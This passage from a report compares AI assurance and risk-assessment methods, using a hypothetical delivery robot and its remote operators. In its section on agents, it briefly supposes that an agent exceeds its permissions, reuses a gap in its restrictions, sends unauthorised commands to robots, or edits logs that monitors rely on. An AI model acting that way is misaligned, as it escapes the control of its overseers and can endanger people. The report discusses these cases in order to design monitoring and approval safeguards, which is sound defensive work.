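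The company also needs a limit on the share of failures that operators miss or stop too late. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $2 per crossing from these failures. With one misjudged crossing in a thousand and an average loss of $10,000, the limit is 20%.

A first test, with 40 misses in 200 staged failures, neither supports the claim nor defeats it, because the true rate could be on either side of the limit. The company therefore plans a larger test with 300 staged failures, no more than one per shift. With six operators on duty each day, the test takes 50 days. The company writes down in advance how it will read the result:

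| Missed or stopped too late | Estimate and 95% interval | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 300 | 15% (11.4% to 19.5%) | Supports it |
| 55 of 300 | 18% (14.4% to 23.1%) | Leaves it open |
| 80 of 300 | 27% (22.0% to 31.9%) | Defeats it |

Writing this down first matters because a team that sees 55 misses will be tempted to excuse ten of them. The company also has to count wrong stops, or operators could pass the test by halting every robot.

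Suppose operators miss 45 of the 300 failures, which supports the claim. A reviewer then divides the failures by whether help requests were waiting. Operators missed 30 of the 75 failures that occurred while requests were waiting (40%), but only 15 of the other 225 (7%). The test was otherwise sound, but the company staged the failures at random times, so only a quarter of them occurred while requests were waiting. Low sun makes real failures cluster when the operator is busy. If half of the real failures happen while requests are waiting, operators will miss about 23% of them, which is over the limit.

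The company could require robots to wait at the kerb while any help request is open. Yu and colleagues point out that a self-driving car without information about the driver's state may hand control to an inattentive driver, and that the car and driver each need information about the other's state. The new rule would give the robot a crude version of that information. If operators then miss 7% of failures, the expected loss falls to about $0.67 per crossing, with a range of $0.41 to $1.07 to account for the small number of misses. These figures come from a test under the old rule, so the company has to repeat the test under the new one.

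The safeguard will also leave more robots standing at dropped kerbs, where they get in the way of wheelchair users, because requests in this example are open a quarter of the time. The case therefore needs another claim, with its own test, about how quickly a waiting robot moves aside. The operations manager could own the residual risk for both claims, since the manager can cut the number of robots per operator or suspend deliveries on sunny afternoons.

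### Four frameworks

The example roughly follows the order that Kapusta and colleagues recommend. In the first phase, developers describe the need and the system, write the claims, and decide what evidence and reviews each claim requires. In the second, they plan and carry out an assessment, analyse the results, make improvements and check that they work, repeating this cycle until the stakeholders accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, developers monitor the system, control changes, investigate incidents and reassess the system at regular intervals.

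Yu and colleagues set out a general procedure for transport. The consultancy Adelard wrote the study *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, published *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), which maps the concerns that an assurance team might have to address. A companion guide, *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), turns that map into a structured interview.

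| Framework | Main steps | What the team examines | Place of people | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues | Prepare, establish and maintain assurance | Claims about a system | Developers document how people interact with the AI; stakeholders accept the case | None reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Identify, assess and mitigate risks | Hazards of an AI function in its setting | Six roles, from developer to bystander | None reported |
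| Adelard | Study the whole system, then the AI component | The "AI-modulated system" | Operators supervise and diagnose failures | Example cases in an earlier regulatory trial |
| Ward and colleagues | Understand, identify, discover and prioritise | Assurance needs of one use of AI | One step finds the points where people and AI interact | Pilot test of the map with stakeholders |

None of these tests compares accidents or missed vulnerabilities with and without the framework, so the choice between them has to depend on how well each suits the task.

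### Finding a place for the vulnerability

Kapusta and colleagues define hazard, mishap, harm and risk, but not vulnerability, which they use mostly to mean weaknesses that fall between specialist reviews. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar flaws but not for images crafted to deceive its AI. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not know that such images could cause an unsafe movement. The robot passes both reviews with the weakness still in place.

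An assurance case can help because its claims can span departments. For example, whether "the robot does not enter the road in front of traffic" is true depends on how the robot responds to stickers on signs as much as on its brakes. Kapusta and colleagues also expect an assurance case to save time, since several reviewers can use the same test results when each might otherwise make the developers repeat the test. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the time saved.

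Kapusta and colleagues' framework leaves most of the difficult choices to the developer's organisation, including how to assess risk, who is responsible for what, and how much risk is acceptable. This makes it easy to combine with existing standards, but it also means that two suppliers of the same kind of robot could complete every step with different limits on missed failures, such as 20% and 50%. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will need more detail.

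Yu and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability that a hazard will arise by its severity. This formula does not obviously account for findings about the operator. If the hazard is "the robot misjudges a crossing" and the risk is $10 per crossing, it stays at $10 whether the operator misses 20% or 50% of failures. The operator's miss rate affects the result only if the assessor redefines the hazard as "the robot misjudges a crossing and nobody stops it", which gives risks of $2 and $5 per crossing.

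Such a finding fits into the car industry's safety standard, which, as Yu and colleagues explain, rates a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability covers whether someone can still avert the harm. Their own scheme lists operator takeover among the ways to make an AI failure less severe. This is slightly misleading for the delivery robot, because a timely stop prevents the injury and a late one may not make it any less severe.

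Their white paper is more helpful on where to put a safeguard. A company can change the system around the AI component, by giving the AI an easier task or less responsibility, or it can change the component itself. The delivery company could restrict its robots to quiet crossings, which lowers the probability of a mistake, or have the AI recommend crossings and let the operator decide. It could also change the detector by training several models and comparing their outputs, though models trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

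Yu and colleagues also grade AI components by role. A supporting component, such as one that recommends music, has nothing to do with the journey. A functional component helps to complete the journey, and a safety-critical one can directly endanger people. Their table lists a stranded vehicle among the hazards of functional components. The delivery robot's route planner might seem functional, and if it strands the robot, the robot can block a dropped kerb. The grade depends on who is nearby, so an assessor should not use it to drop a component from the analysis early.

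They acknowledge that there is currently no way to be confident that a team has identified every hazard, and that it is difficult to measure what a system loses when automation takes over work in which people used to prevent accidents. For example, a courier who waves a child back from the kerb leaves no record of it, so a claim that a delivery robot is "as safe as a courier" could overlook accidents that the courier prevented.

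### What the frameworks expect of people

Adelard recommends looking at the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI, before analysing the hazards of the AI component. This is because current AI often has no complete specification of correct behaviour and reaches its outputs in ways that nobody can readily inspect, so testing the component provides only limited assurance. If the surrounding system can tolerate the AI's mistakes, less needs to be proved about the component itself.

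Part of that burden then moves to the operators. According to the study, they may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose the AI's "pathologies" (its characteristic ways of going wrong) from the symptoms. This is harder than pressing a stop button. If a delivery robot kept hesitating, its operator would have to work out whether the cause was glare, a dirty lens or a doctored sign, each of which calls for a different response. A company that relied on such diagnosis would need to add the claim "the operator identifies the cause correctly" and test it separately, because the 300 staged crossings measured only whether operators stopped the robot.

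The time people have to check an AI's output greatly affects vulnerability. Adelard notes that many proposed uses of AI in nuclear power are in design and maintenance, where checking an output before anyone acts on it may be more practical. An engineer might have a week to examine a recommendation to replace a pump, whereas the robot's operator has 1.3 seconds. The same AI error rate therefore leaves the pavement far more vulnerable than the pump.

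Software updates complicate claims about people. A system that keeps learning in use needs evidence that all its possible changes in behaviour are safe, and Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. The study therefore mostly assumes systems that stop learning before deployment. The delivery company could also stop its detector learning before deployment, but each new version could still put the 50-day test out of date. A shorter test on the new version might be enough if its mistakes look similar to the old version's on the operator's screen, and the company should define "similar" in the case.

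Adelard had already tried out parts of such cases in 2023, when it supported a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which regulators and developers explore a technology together, and wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the systems under study. The exercise identified aspects of assurance that are difficult for AI. The new study also mentions that generative AI might draft safety cases and other safety documents. A reviewer would want to know whether the same model had written the robot's software, since the same mistake could then be missed in both the software and the safety case.

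CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, is more pessimistic. It argues that current assurance methods, including the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, are inadequate for teams of people and highly autonomous machines. Commanders remain responsible for what such a team does, but no method links the behaviour they want from the whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. Kapusta and colleagues' framework bases its definitions of hazard, mishap and risk on MIL-STD-882E. If CRUSER is right, the framework can organise the evidence about a human-machine team, but developers will still lack a way to derive some of the claims.

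### MITRE's interviews

According to MITRE (2024), AI assurance consists of discovering needs, characterising and prioritising risks, evaluating them and managing them. The Risk Discovery Protocol covers the beginning of this process. A facilitator interviews the people responsible for an AI system over at least two sessions, ideally three, and produces a report on their priorities.

1. In the "understand" phase, the facilitator asks what problem the system addresses, how it works, which algorithms it uses, how mature it is, where people are involved, and what should happen if everything goes right.
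2. In "identify", the interviewees describe their concerns and the reasons for them, including concerns they have already resolved and ones that may arise after deployment.
3. In "discover", they place those concerns on MITRE's map and look at the rest of the map, and at similar projects, for needs they had not considered.
4. In "prioritise", they rank the needs and rate the likelihood and severity of what could happen if nobody addressed them, first for the system as it is and then for the system once deployed.

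The facilitator repeats many answers back in the interviewee's own words to catch misunderstandings. The facilitator also records the kind of reason behind each concern. The seven kinds include direct observation, a review of an earlier incident, inference from experience, official policy and tradition.

This record would be useful in an assurance case. Suppose the delivery company's manager lists two worries, that operators miss failures late in the shift and that thieves will take over a robot by radio. The first comes from watching operators at work and the second from tradition, since every robotics firm worries about it. These labels don't establish which risk is greater, but so far the manager has evidence to show a reviewer only for the first.

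Rating the risk twice, at pilot scale and at full scale, also helps. The risk that an operator misses a failure may be low when they watch two robots during a pilot project, but it may be the largest risk in the report once they watch ten.

The interview is based on a map of 11 categories and 66 specific needs. Ward and colleagues started from about 50 documents on AI assurance and picked the ten most comprehensive. They separated ideas that some documents combined and merged ideas that had different names. After specialists reviewed a draft, the team tested it with stakeholders, then checked it against a random selection of the remaining documents until it needed no more changes. This is good evidence that the map covers the content of existing documents, but a weakness missing from all of them would probably be missing from the map too.

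The 66 needs include "reduce threats and vulnerabilities", in the category "secure", and "support human awareness", in the category "human empowered". An assessor who looked for vulnerabilities only under the first need would find an open data link but miss an overloaded operator. Some needs appear in several categories. Resilience, for example, comes under "effective", "secure" and "safe", so two teams could file the same finding under different categories.

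Ward and colleagues list freedom from vulnerabilities throughout a system's life among the generally accepted goals of AI assurance. No delivery robot can meet this goal in the conditional sense of vulnerability, because there will always be some event it is not prepared for. Kapusta and colleagues choose a more realistic standard. They accept that no system is entirely free of risk, and assess whether the known residual risks and the risks from not fully understanding the system are acceptable.

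The protocol comes close to breaking human-automation risk into vulnerabilities. In the seventh step of the "understand" phase, the interviewees list where people are in, on or out of the loop, and which human and AI tasks depend on each other. None of the protocol's 21 steps is specifically for working out how each of these points of contact between people and AI could fail. Larwood and colleagues' questions fill this gap because they apply to one exchange at a time. A team could take the contact points from MITRE's interview, ask Larwood's questions about each, and turn every plausible failure into a claim with a test.

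The interview's findings also depend on who attends. MITRE's direct customer is the stakeholder who brings the system in, often backed by a sponsor. A developer may know the algorithm well but not know that operators regularly silence an alarm. A facilitator can invite operators, or pedestrians who use wheelchairs, but the company would have to think of including them.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's more specialised scheme for security, helps organisations choose and assess security controls for threats specific to AI. It is based on NIST standards and ATLAS, MITRE's framework of such threats. Once the interview had identified the robot's data link as a concern, a team could use SAFE-AI to select protections for it.

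### Risk that changes after approval

A system and its surroundings can change after its assurance case is accepted. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to watch for signs of change such as data drift, in which inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. They do not say how to estimate risk from such signs.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would do this continuously. They define risk as the expected harm from an AI system over a given period, and divide it roughly into three parts:

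R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

D stands for datasets, H for hardware and M for models and algorithms. The software cannot observe any of these risks directly, so it infers them from how the AI and its environment interact, in a repeating cycle:

1. It predicts the next interaction.
2. It measures the surprise, which is the difference between the prediction and what happened.
3. It estimates which of the three risks could explain the surprise.
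4. It updates its own model and its policy for controlling the AI.

The software separates quick changes in behaviour from slow changes in risk, so that it does not treat one odd crossing as a sign that the robot is deteriorating. It takes its starting estimates from ratings of each component. Each component also has a risk budget, and the software adapts the AI system's use of data, hardware or models to keep the risk acceptable.

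If the delivery robots hesitate more often in a rainy week, the cause could be dirty cameras, which are a hardware problem, or a lack of rainy scenes in the training images, which is a data problem. Both could produce the same hesitation. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not identify the source, and they allow the software to learn from records that link known behaviours to known causes. The company could create such a record cheaply by cleaning the lenses on half the fleet. If only those robots stopped hesitating, dirty cameras were the cause.

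For a human-automation system, the most important omission from Banerjee and Raju's three-part division is human oversight. They describe the division as a deliberately restricted first approximation and say that users may add components for human oversight, deployment context or external tools. But adding another term would not be enough for the delivery robot. Suppose that data, hardware and model problems together cause one failure per 1,000 crossings, and the average loss is again $10,000.

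| Source of failure | Failures per 10,000 crossings | Expected loss per crossing if the operator misses 20% | If the operator misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Hardware | 1 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Model | 4 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Total | 10 | $2.00 | $5.00 |

If the company doubles the number of robots per operator and the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, the loss from every source grows by the same factor, although nothing inside the robots has changed. Software with only the three components would have to attribute the increase to the data, the hardware or the model, and could respond only by changing those.

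Adding a fourth component worth $3 for oversight would give the right total of $5 but the wrong savings from improvements. With the overstretched operator, better training data that halved the data failures would save $1.25 per crossing. A model that kept the data risk at $1.00 and added $3 for oversight would predict a saving of only $0.50. Oversight multiplies the other risks, so the model must include terms for the interaction between oversight and each source of failure. Banerjee and Raju allow for interaction terms "where appropriate".

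Under stated assumptions, the paper provides mathematical guarantees, such as that risk stays within its budget and that the software detects problems within a certain delay. A guarantee about estimated risk protects pedestrians only if the estimate tracks the real harm. The paper's demonstration is an illustrative example, so evidence that the estimate does so would have to come from a fleet of robots.

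### General-purpose models and agents

A claim about the "intended outcomes" of a general-purpose AI model means little until someone specifies the use, because the model may draft a letter for one user and write control software for another. A delivery robot, by contrast, has one job, and its assessors can list the conditions in which it will do it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is an earlier proposal for joining risk assessment to assurance.

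Charnetzki (2025), a case study in testing an AI-enabled system, lists six critical scenarios for AI that generates content and names MITRE's protocol among its sources. Three concern what the AI produces or what people use it for: a malicious user obtaining malicious content, unauthorised use, and unacceptable output in response to an innocent request. The other three concern the people who receive the output, who may fail to detect that it is poor, be unable to correct it, or rely on the system too much or too little.

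Charnetzki calls all six "hazard scenarios", but the three about the recipients are vulnerabilities in the sense used for the robot's operator. They do damage only when the output is already bad. Assessors can also test them in the same way, by planting errors in the output and counting how many the users find and correct.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often with access to software tools. Small error rates add up over many actions. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one action out of 10,000, the chance that it does so at least once in a task of 500 actions is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. A monitor that blocks 90% of these violations reduces the chance of an unblocked one to about 0.5%. Both figures assume that the actions are independent, but an agent that has found a gap in its restrictions may use it again, and a monitor that missed the first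 violation will probably miss the repeats.

Some researchers let the amount of control depend on the task. Banerjee and Raju describe a proposal by Marín and Chaudhary to let an agent act only when its capacity exceeds a bound on the unobserved risk by a safety margin. In Pan and Hou's scheme, riskier tasks get more intensive review. An assurance case for either would need evidence that the risk estimates are accurate for the most dangerous tasks, since a dangerous task with a low estimate would get the least scrutiny.

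Attackers and targets are usually treated as separate, but an agent can also be both a source of threat and part of the system being assessed. Suppose the delivery company gives an agent access to its maintenance server to write and test software updates. The company can claim that no outsider can use the agent to send movement commands to the robots. It also has to claim that the agent will not send them itself without authorisation, which it might do if moving a real robot were the quickest way to check an update. A password may support the claim about outsiders but not the claim about the agent, which already has the password. Requiring a technician to approve every command from the server would support both claims, provided that the agent cannot approve commands itself.

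Testing such an agent needs its own assurance case. To learn whether the agent would exceed its permissions, assessors have to give it an opportunity to do so. If the test server is still connected to the working robots, the test can cause the accident it was meant to rule out. Before the test begins, the company should therefore establish the claim that nothing the agent does in the test can reach a real robot. The evidence should come from people and equipment outside the agent's control. If the only record is a log that the agent can edit, a clean log is not evidence that the agent stayed within its limits.

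## Comparison with hazard, failure and system-theoretic analysis

An assurance case can use evidence from several kinds of analysis, each starting from a different question. Applying them all to one event shows how much the starting question affects what analysts find.

Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a road when low sun dazzles its cameras, and its software can no longer determine whether the far lane is clear. Under the crossing rule, a robot that is unsure must stop and request help from the operator. The developers wrote the rule with a robot at the kerb in mind but didn't limit it to the kerb, so the robot stops in a traffic lane. The operator is steering another robot around roadworks and takes 40 seconds to get to the request.

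A system can cause harm even when no part has broken and the software has followed its specification. Thieme and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the San Francisco robotaxis. Stopping is not always the safest way for a system to fail, and the taxis might have caused less disruption if they had driven to a parking space first. Even a crash between empty vehicles could lead to deaths if it blocked an evacuation or the way to a hospital.

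### Hazard analysis with a risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, is a well-known example of hazard analysis with a risk matrix. Analysts first ask what conditions could lead to harm, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.

1. They list the hazards.
2. They rate the severity of each from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible).
3. They rate its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
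4. They combine the two into a code, such as 1A for the worst risks.
5. They reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design. If that isn't enough, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last.
6. They rate the hazard again, and someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk.

The robot's hazard is "stationary in a traffic lane". A motorcyclist could die, so the severity is 1. If the company considers this unlikely and chooses D ("remote"), the code is 1D. The order of preference in step 5 is useful here because it puts fixing the stopping rule ahead of adding a page to the operators' manual. But the code doesn't record why the robot stopped or that the operator was busy. Kaber and Zahabi's version of the grid includes the operator's reliability, so it would at least reflect that the operator was busy.

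D is also hard to justify for a new machine. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT master's thesis (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), gives the example of Boeing's 787. Boeing predicted one battery failure per 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

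Gregorian and Yoo also interviewed 23 people who work on risk in US defence programmes. Many described risk analysis as a formality to complete before a meeting. Organisations working on the same programme sometimes used risk matrices of different sizes or meant different things by "low probability", so a risk's ranking could change when one organisation passed it to another.

Learned software makes the standard harder to apply, because engineers often have no complete specification to check it against. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes a partial remedy of setting limits and showing that any behaviour within them is safe. The company could require that a robot never stand still in a lane, however its detector behaves. The guarantee would still depend on assumptions that are hard to check, such as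 that the map of the lanes is accurate.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. Analysts record in a worksheet how each component could fail, trace the effects on the whole system and rank the results. For the robot, the worksheet might show that a seized motor or a flat battery would leave it in the road, and that a dropped data link would keep its request from reaching the operator.

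A fault tree works backwards from one accident. Analysts ask what could directly cause the accident, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur.

Suppose the top event in a fault tree is "the robot stays in a traffic lane for more than ten seconds", and that in 100,000 crossings this happens once because a motor seizes, twice because a battery dies and 50 times because the stopping rule halts the robot. Analysts who considered only broken parts would account for 3 of the 53 events. A fault tree can include the other 50, but only if the analysts think to add the stopping rule.

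After a stop caused by the rule, the robot stays in the lane only if the operator is also slow to respond. If the operator is busy 25% of the time, the rule leads to 12.5 long stops. A robot with a seized motor or a dead battery stays in the lane even if the operator responds at once, so broken parts cause 3 of the 15.5 long stops, or about a fifth. The 12.5 figure would be higher if low sun stopped robots and kept the operator busy at the same time.

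### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment quantifies the answers to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about scenarios, likelihood and consequences. Analysts choose an initiating event and follow the branches that lead from it to different outcomes. They estimate the event's frequency and the probability of each branch, then add up the results to get the expected frequency of each kind of harm.

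The initiating event here is a stop caused by the rule. With 50 stops per 100,000 crossings and 200 crossings per shift, each operator has one stop every ten shifts on average. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Operator free | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops | 75% | 25% |
| A vehicle arrives before the robot moves | 10% | 60% |
| The driver then fails to avoid the robot | 1% | 1% |
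| Collisions per 100,000 stops | 75 | 150 |

Only a quarter of the stops happen while the operator is busy, but two-thirds of the collisions do. With six operators on duty every day, the company would have about 219 stops a year and one collision every two years. If low sun caused half of the stops to happen while the operator is busy, the company would have a collision about every 16 months.

The company can use the same figures to compare remedies. Answering requests from robots in the road first might reduce the 60% to 20%, which would lower the total from 225 collisions per 100,000 stops to 125. Software that returned the robot to the kerb in 80% of cases would lower the total to 45, provided the return was safe. The matrix would not distinguish between these remedies if both left the risk at 1D.

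The calculation covers only the branches that the analysts draw, and the company has little data for them. It can measure its operators' response times, but it cannot reasonably wait for collisions to measure how often drivers hit a stationary robot.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), based on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen even if every part is reliable, because the commands that pass between the parts lead to a dangerous state. The analysis has four steps:

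1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, such as missing or badly timed commands, as in Jamieson's analysis.
4. Find loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

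STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and their causes, which engineers turn into design constraints. Larwood and colleagues' interaction analysis also covers exchanges between person and machine, but STPA's control structure extends to managers and organisations.

The analysis of the robot might find these unsafe actions:

- The software stops the robot in a traffic lane.
- The operator does not tell the robot to move in time.
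- The operator, relying on delayed video, tells the robot to move as a vehicle approaches.
- The shift supervisor gives one operator ten robots at a time of day when many of them need help.

The loss scenario for the first action leads directly to the rule written for the kerb. For the second action, the analysts might find that the operator's screen lists requests in order of arrival, so a robot in the road waits behind others that are safely on the pavement. The company could then add the constraint that requests from robots in the road always come first.

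Gregorian and Yoo write that STPA can identify hazards better than traditional methods. The robot example supports this, but it favours STPA because no component fails in the example. FMEA would find a worn motor more directly. Counting the findings would not show which method is better either, since the matrix has one entry for this event and STPA has four, all of which concern the same hazard.

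STPA produces no probabilities, which is an advantage when there are no data but leaves a long, unranked list of scenarios. If an analysis produces 125 scenarios and a manager has money for ten changes, the manager still has to decide which scenarios to address.

### A matrix without probability

Gregorian and Yoo propose ranking the results of STPA by how well safeguards control them. Their matrix keeps severity on one axis and replaces probability with mitigation effectiveness on the other. A design change that makes the problem less likely scores 3, detecting the problem and responding to it scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. Analysts add these scores, counting each kind of safeguard once, so the maximum is 6. Problems that the design removes completely have their own category.

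To comply with MIL-STD-882E, the method matches each score to a probability level. Having no safeguards corresponds to "frequent", a score of 1 to "probable", 2 or 3 to "occasional", 4 or 5 to "remote" and 6 to "improbable". If the delivery company changes the stopping rule, adds an alarm and trains its operators, the robot's score is 6 and another mid-road stop counts as "improbable".

Rating likelihood by the kind of safeguard in place shifts attention from estimating how often a problem will occur to preventing it, and analysts can do this before the machine is built. But the score doesn't reflect how well the safeguard works, so an alarm that operators miss half the time scores the same as one they almost never miss. The score also ignores how often the problem would occur without safeguards, so a fault expected once in a century counts as "frequent" if it has no safeguard.

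The severity calculation has a more serious flaw. Analysts estimate the severity with each safeguard alone, average the results and round down. Gregorian and Yoo use the example of a cliffside path. A guard rail prevents falls but doesn't make a fall less deadly, so the severity with the rail alone is 1. With a safety net alone, it is 4, or negligible. They conclude that the severity with both is negligible, but by their own formula it is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or critical.

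Removing the guard rail would therefore improve the severity score from 2 to 4. The effectiveness score would stay at 3, because both safeguards are design changes. On this matrix, the path looks safer without the rail. Scoring the severity that remains with all safeguards in place would avoid this.

Gregorian and Yoo recommend that the people who propose safeguards not rate the safeguards' effect on severity, since they may be too optimistic. This is good advice for any of these methods. They demonstrate the matrix on a hypothetical military helicopter, so there is no accident record to compare with the scores.

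### Estimating risk during operation

The estimates so far do not change with conditions, such as the time of day, unless analysts recalculate them. A robot could instead update its own estimate as conditions change. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that does this with bow-tie diagrams, in which threats on the left lead to a central event, which leads to consequences on the right. Barriers on each side may stop the sequence. "Threat" here includes events without intent, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

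Before deployment, engineers draw the diagram and use simulations to estimate how well each barrier works in different conditions. During operation, monitors report the conditions, and the software recalculates the risk:

rate of harm = rate of threat × chance that barrier 1 fails × chance that barrier 2 fails

If several threats can cause the central event, the software adds their contributions. Hartsell and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated car. The threats were pedestrians and other vehicles, the central event was approaching one of them too fast, and the consequence was a collision. The first barrier was the learned system that steered the car, which worked less well when its cameras were blurred or blocked. The second was automatic emergency braking, which relied on radar and worked less well in rain.

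One study compared a fixed estimate of a car's collision risk with estimates that changed with conditions. The fixed estimate was 0.829 collisions per minute, the car's average over 608 simulated runs. The changing estimates fitted the collisions in those runs better, even though the fixed estimate was calculated from the same collisions. The difference in log-likelihood was 30.9, which is strong evidence of a better fit, but the changing estimates made each run's outcome only about 5% more probable on average. They also tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision per minute.

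Suppose the delivery robot stops in the road once in 4,000 crossings in good light, and 0.1% of those stops end in a collision when the operator is free. In low sun it stops once in 400 crossings, and 0.6% of those stops end in a collision when the operator is busy. A collision is 60 times as likely on a crossing in the second situation, so a robot that calculated this at the kerb could wait. The calculation helps much less when the robot is already halfway across. Hartsell and colleagues suggest switching to a safe state when the risk exceeds a threshold. For their car that meant stopping, which would leave the delivery robot in the traffic lane.

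It is also hard to measure how often a reliable barrier fails. Hartsell and colleagues estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures plus one by the number of trials plus two. After 300 trials without a failure, the estimate is 1 in 302. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that estimate is about 33 times too high. Their prototype crashed often enough to provide sufficient data, but they acknowledge that rare failures in a finished product would need more targeted simulations.

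The framework also assumes that barriers fail independently in any given set of conditions and that events occur in a linear sequence. The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers another 2.7 metres during the added time.

### The vulnerability-based assessment

In a vulnerability-based assessment, the assessors start from a situation in which the robot has stopped and the operator is busy, and ask what would then make harm more likely or worse. In the figures above, 0.6% of such stops end in a collision, compared with 0.1% when the operator is free, so the system is six times as vulnerable when the operator is busy.

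They would also look at what produces the 0.6%. The robot is low and grey and has no flashing light, so drivers notice it late. Passers-by cannot move it because its wheels lock when it stops. Motorcyclists and cyclists would suffer most in a collision. A flashing light, a release handle and a better queue on the operator's screen would all help whatever caused the stop, including some hardware failures that a corrected stopping rule would not address.

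The assessment does not show how often robots stop in the road. The assessors might never look at the rule unless they chose an earlier event, such as "low sun dazzles the cameras".

| Method | Finds in this event | Misses | Needs as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A severe hazard that needs action | Why the robot stopped; the operator's workload | A list of hazards; ratings of severity and probability |
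| FMEA and fault trees | Broken parts that could strand the robot; combinations of causes | The stopping rule, unless someone adds it | A parts list; failure rates for calculations |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How often collisions happen; which remedy prevents more | Branches that nobody draws | Frequencies of stops, delays and collisions |
| STPA | The stopping rule; the badly ordered queue; the supervisor's part | How likely each scenario is | A description of commands, feedback and responsibilities |
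| Estimation during operation | When a crossing is unusually dangerous | Hazards outside the diagram | Working monitors; many simulations |
| Vulnerability-based assessment | What turns a stop into an injury; who would suffer most | How often stops occur; often their cause | Response times; tests of visibility; knowledge of road users |

Using every method on every event would cost too much. Thieme and colleagues note that there are still no clear criteria for when an existing method is adequate and when a new one is worth the cost of training people and changing procedures. For this event, the company could begin with STPA, since it needs little data and leads to the faulty rule. It could then use the vulnerability-based assessment for stops that the new rule does not prevent, and calculate probabilities only where it must choose which remedies to fund.

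### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed methods from security and hardware engineering without noticing what those methods are for. The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the natural environment. Security means preventing hostile people or conditions from harming the system.
2. Threat modelling belongs to security. Analysts use it to find ways in which someone could read a system's data, alter them or make the system unavailable.
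3. A system can harm people without any attacker, even while it does what its designers intended.
4. A threat model therefore cannot establish safety on its own.
5. Component-failure methods such as FMEA rely on parts that fail at random, at rates engineers can measure.
6. Software failures are systematic. They come from the design, and only a change to the design removes them. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.
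7. Component-failure methods therefore cannot establish that an AI system is safe either.

The conclusion about threat models is sound. The stopped robot, for example, would have stayed in the road even with perfect protection against intruders. Khlaaf wants to keep threat models, but as part of a wider safety assessment, since a threat can be a kind of hazard.

Safety and security are less distinct in practice. Jamieson's analysis of power generators is a security method, but it starts from physical damage and works back to the attacker. It still wouldn't identify the stopping rule, because it covers only deliberate harm.

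The conclusion about component-failure methods is right if it concerns failure rates for parts, since a robot with a reliable camera and motor can still be unsafe. But Khlaaf goes further and calls hardware techniques inapplicable to machine-learning models. Analysts can list "the detector misses a cyclist" as a failure mode and trace its effects without assuming that it happens at random. Its probability can also be meaningful if changing conditions trigger the failure. The resulting worksheet would be incomplete but still useful.

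The argument also applies to AI developers who equate safety with alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement like any other, and argues that a system that meets it can still do harm. In one of her examples, the system requirement for an automated car is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement while violating the safety requirement.

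### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf's alternative starts by defining where and how people will use the system. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not aircraft in general. She extends the operational design domain from cars to AI with five categories:

| Category | What assessors list | For the delivery robot |
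|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Grocery delivery on city streets |
| Users and agents | The people involved and their roles | Remote operator, customers, people who label the training images |
| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which harm can arise | Cameras, detector, operator's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | A wheelchair user whom the robot blocks |
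| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Robots, data, money |

Assessors choose one application and a level of detail, such as the design or a single component. They then go through combinations of the categories and record each hazard, its triggers and its possible effects. They rate each hazard on a grid adapted from MIL-STD-882E, then choose safeguards and rate it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards become safety requirements.

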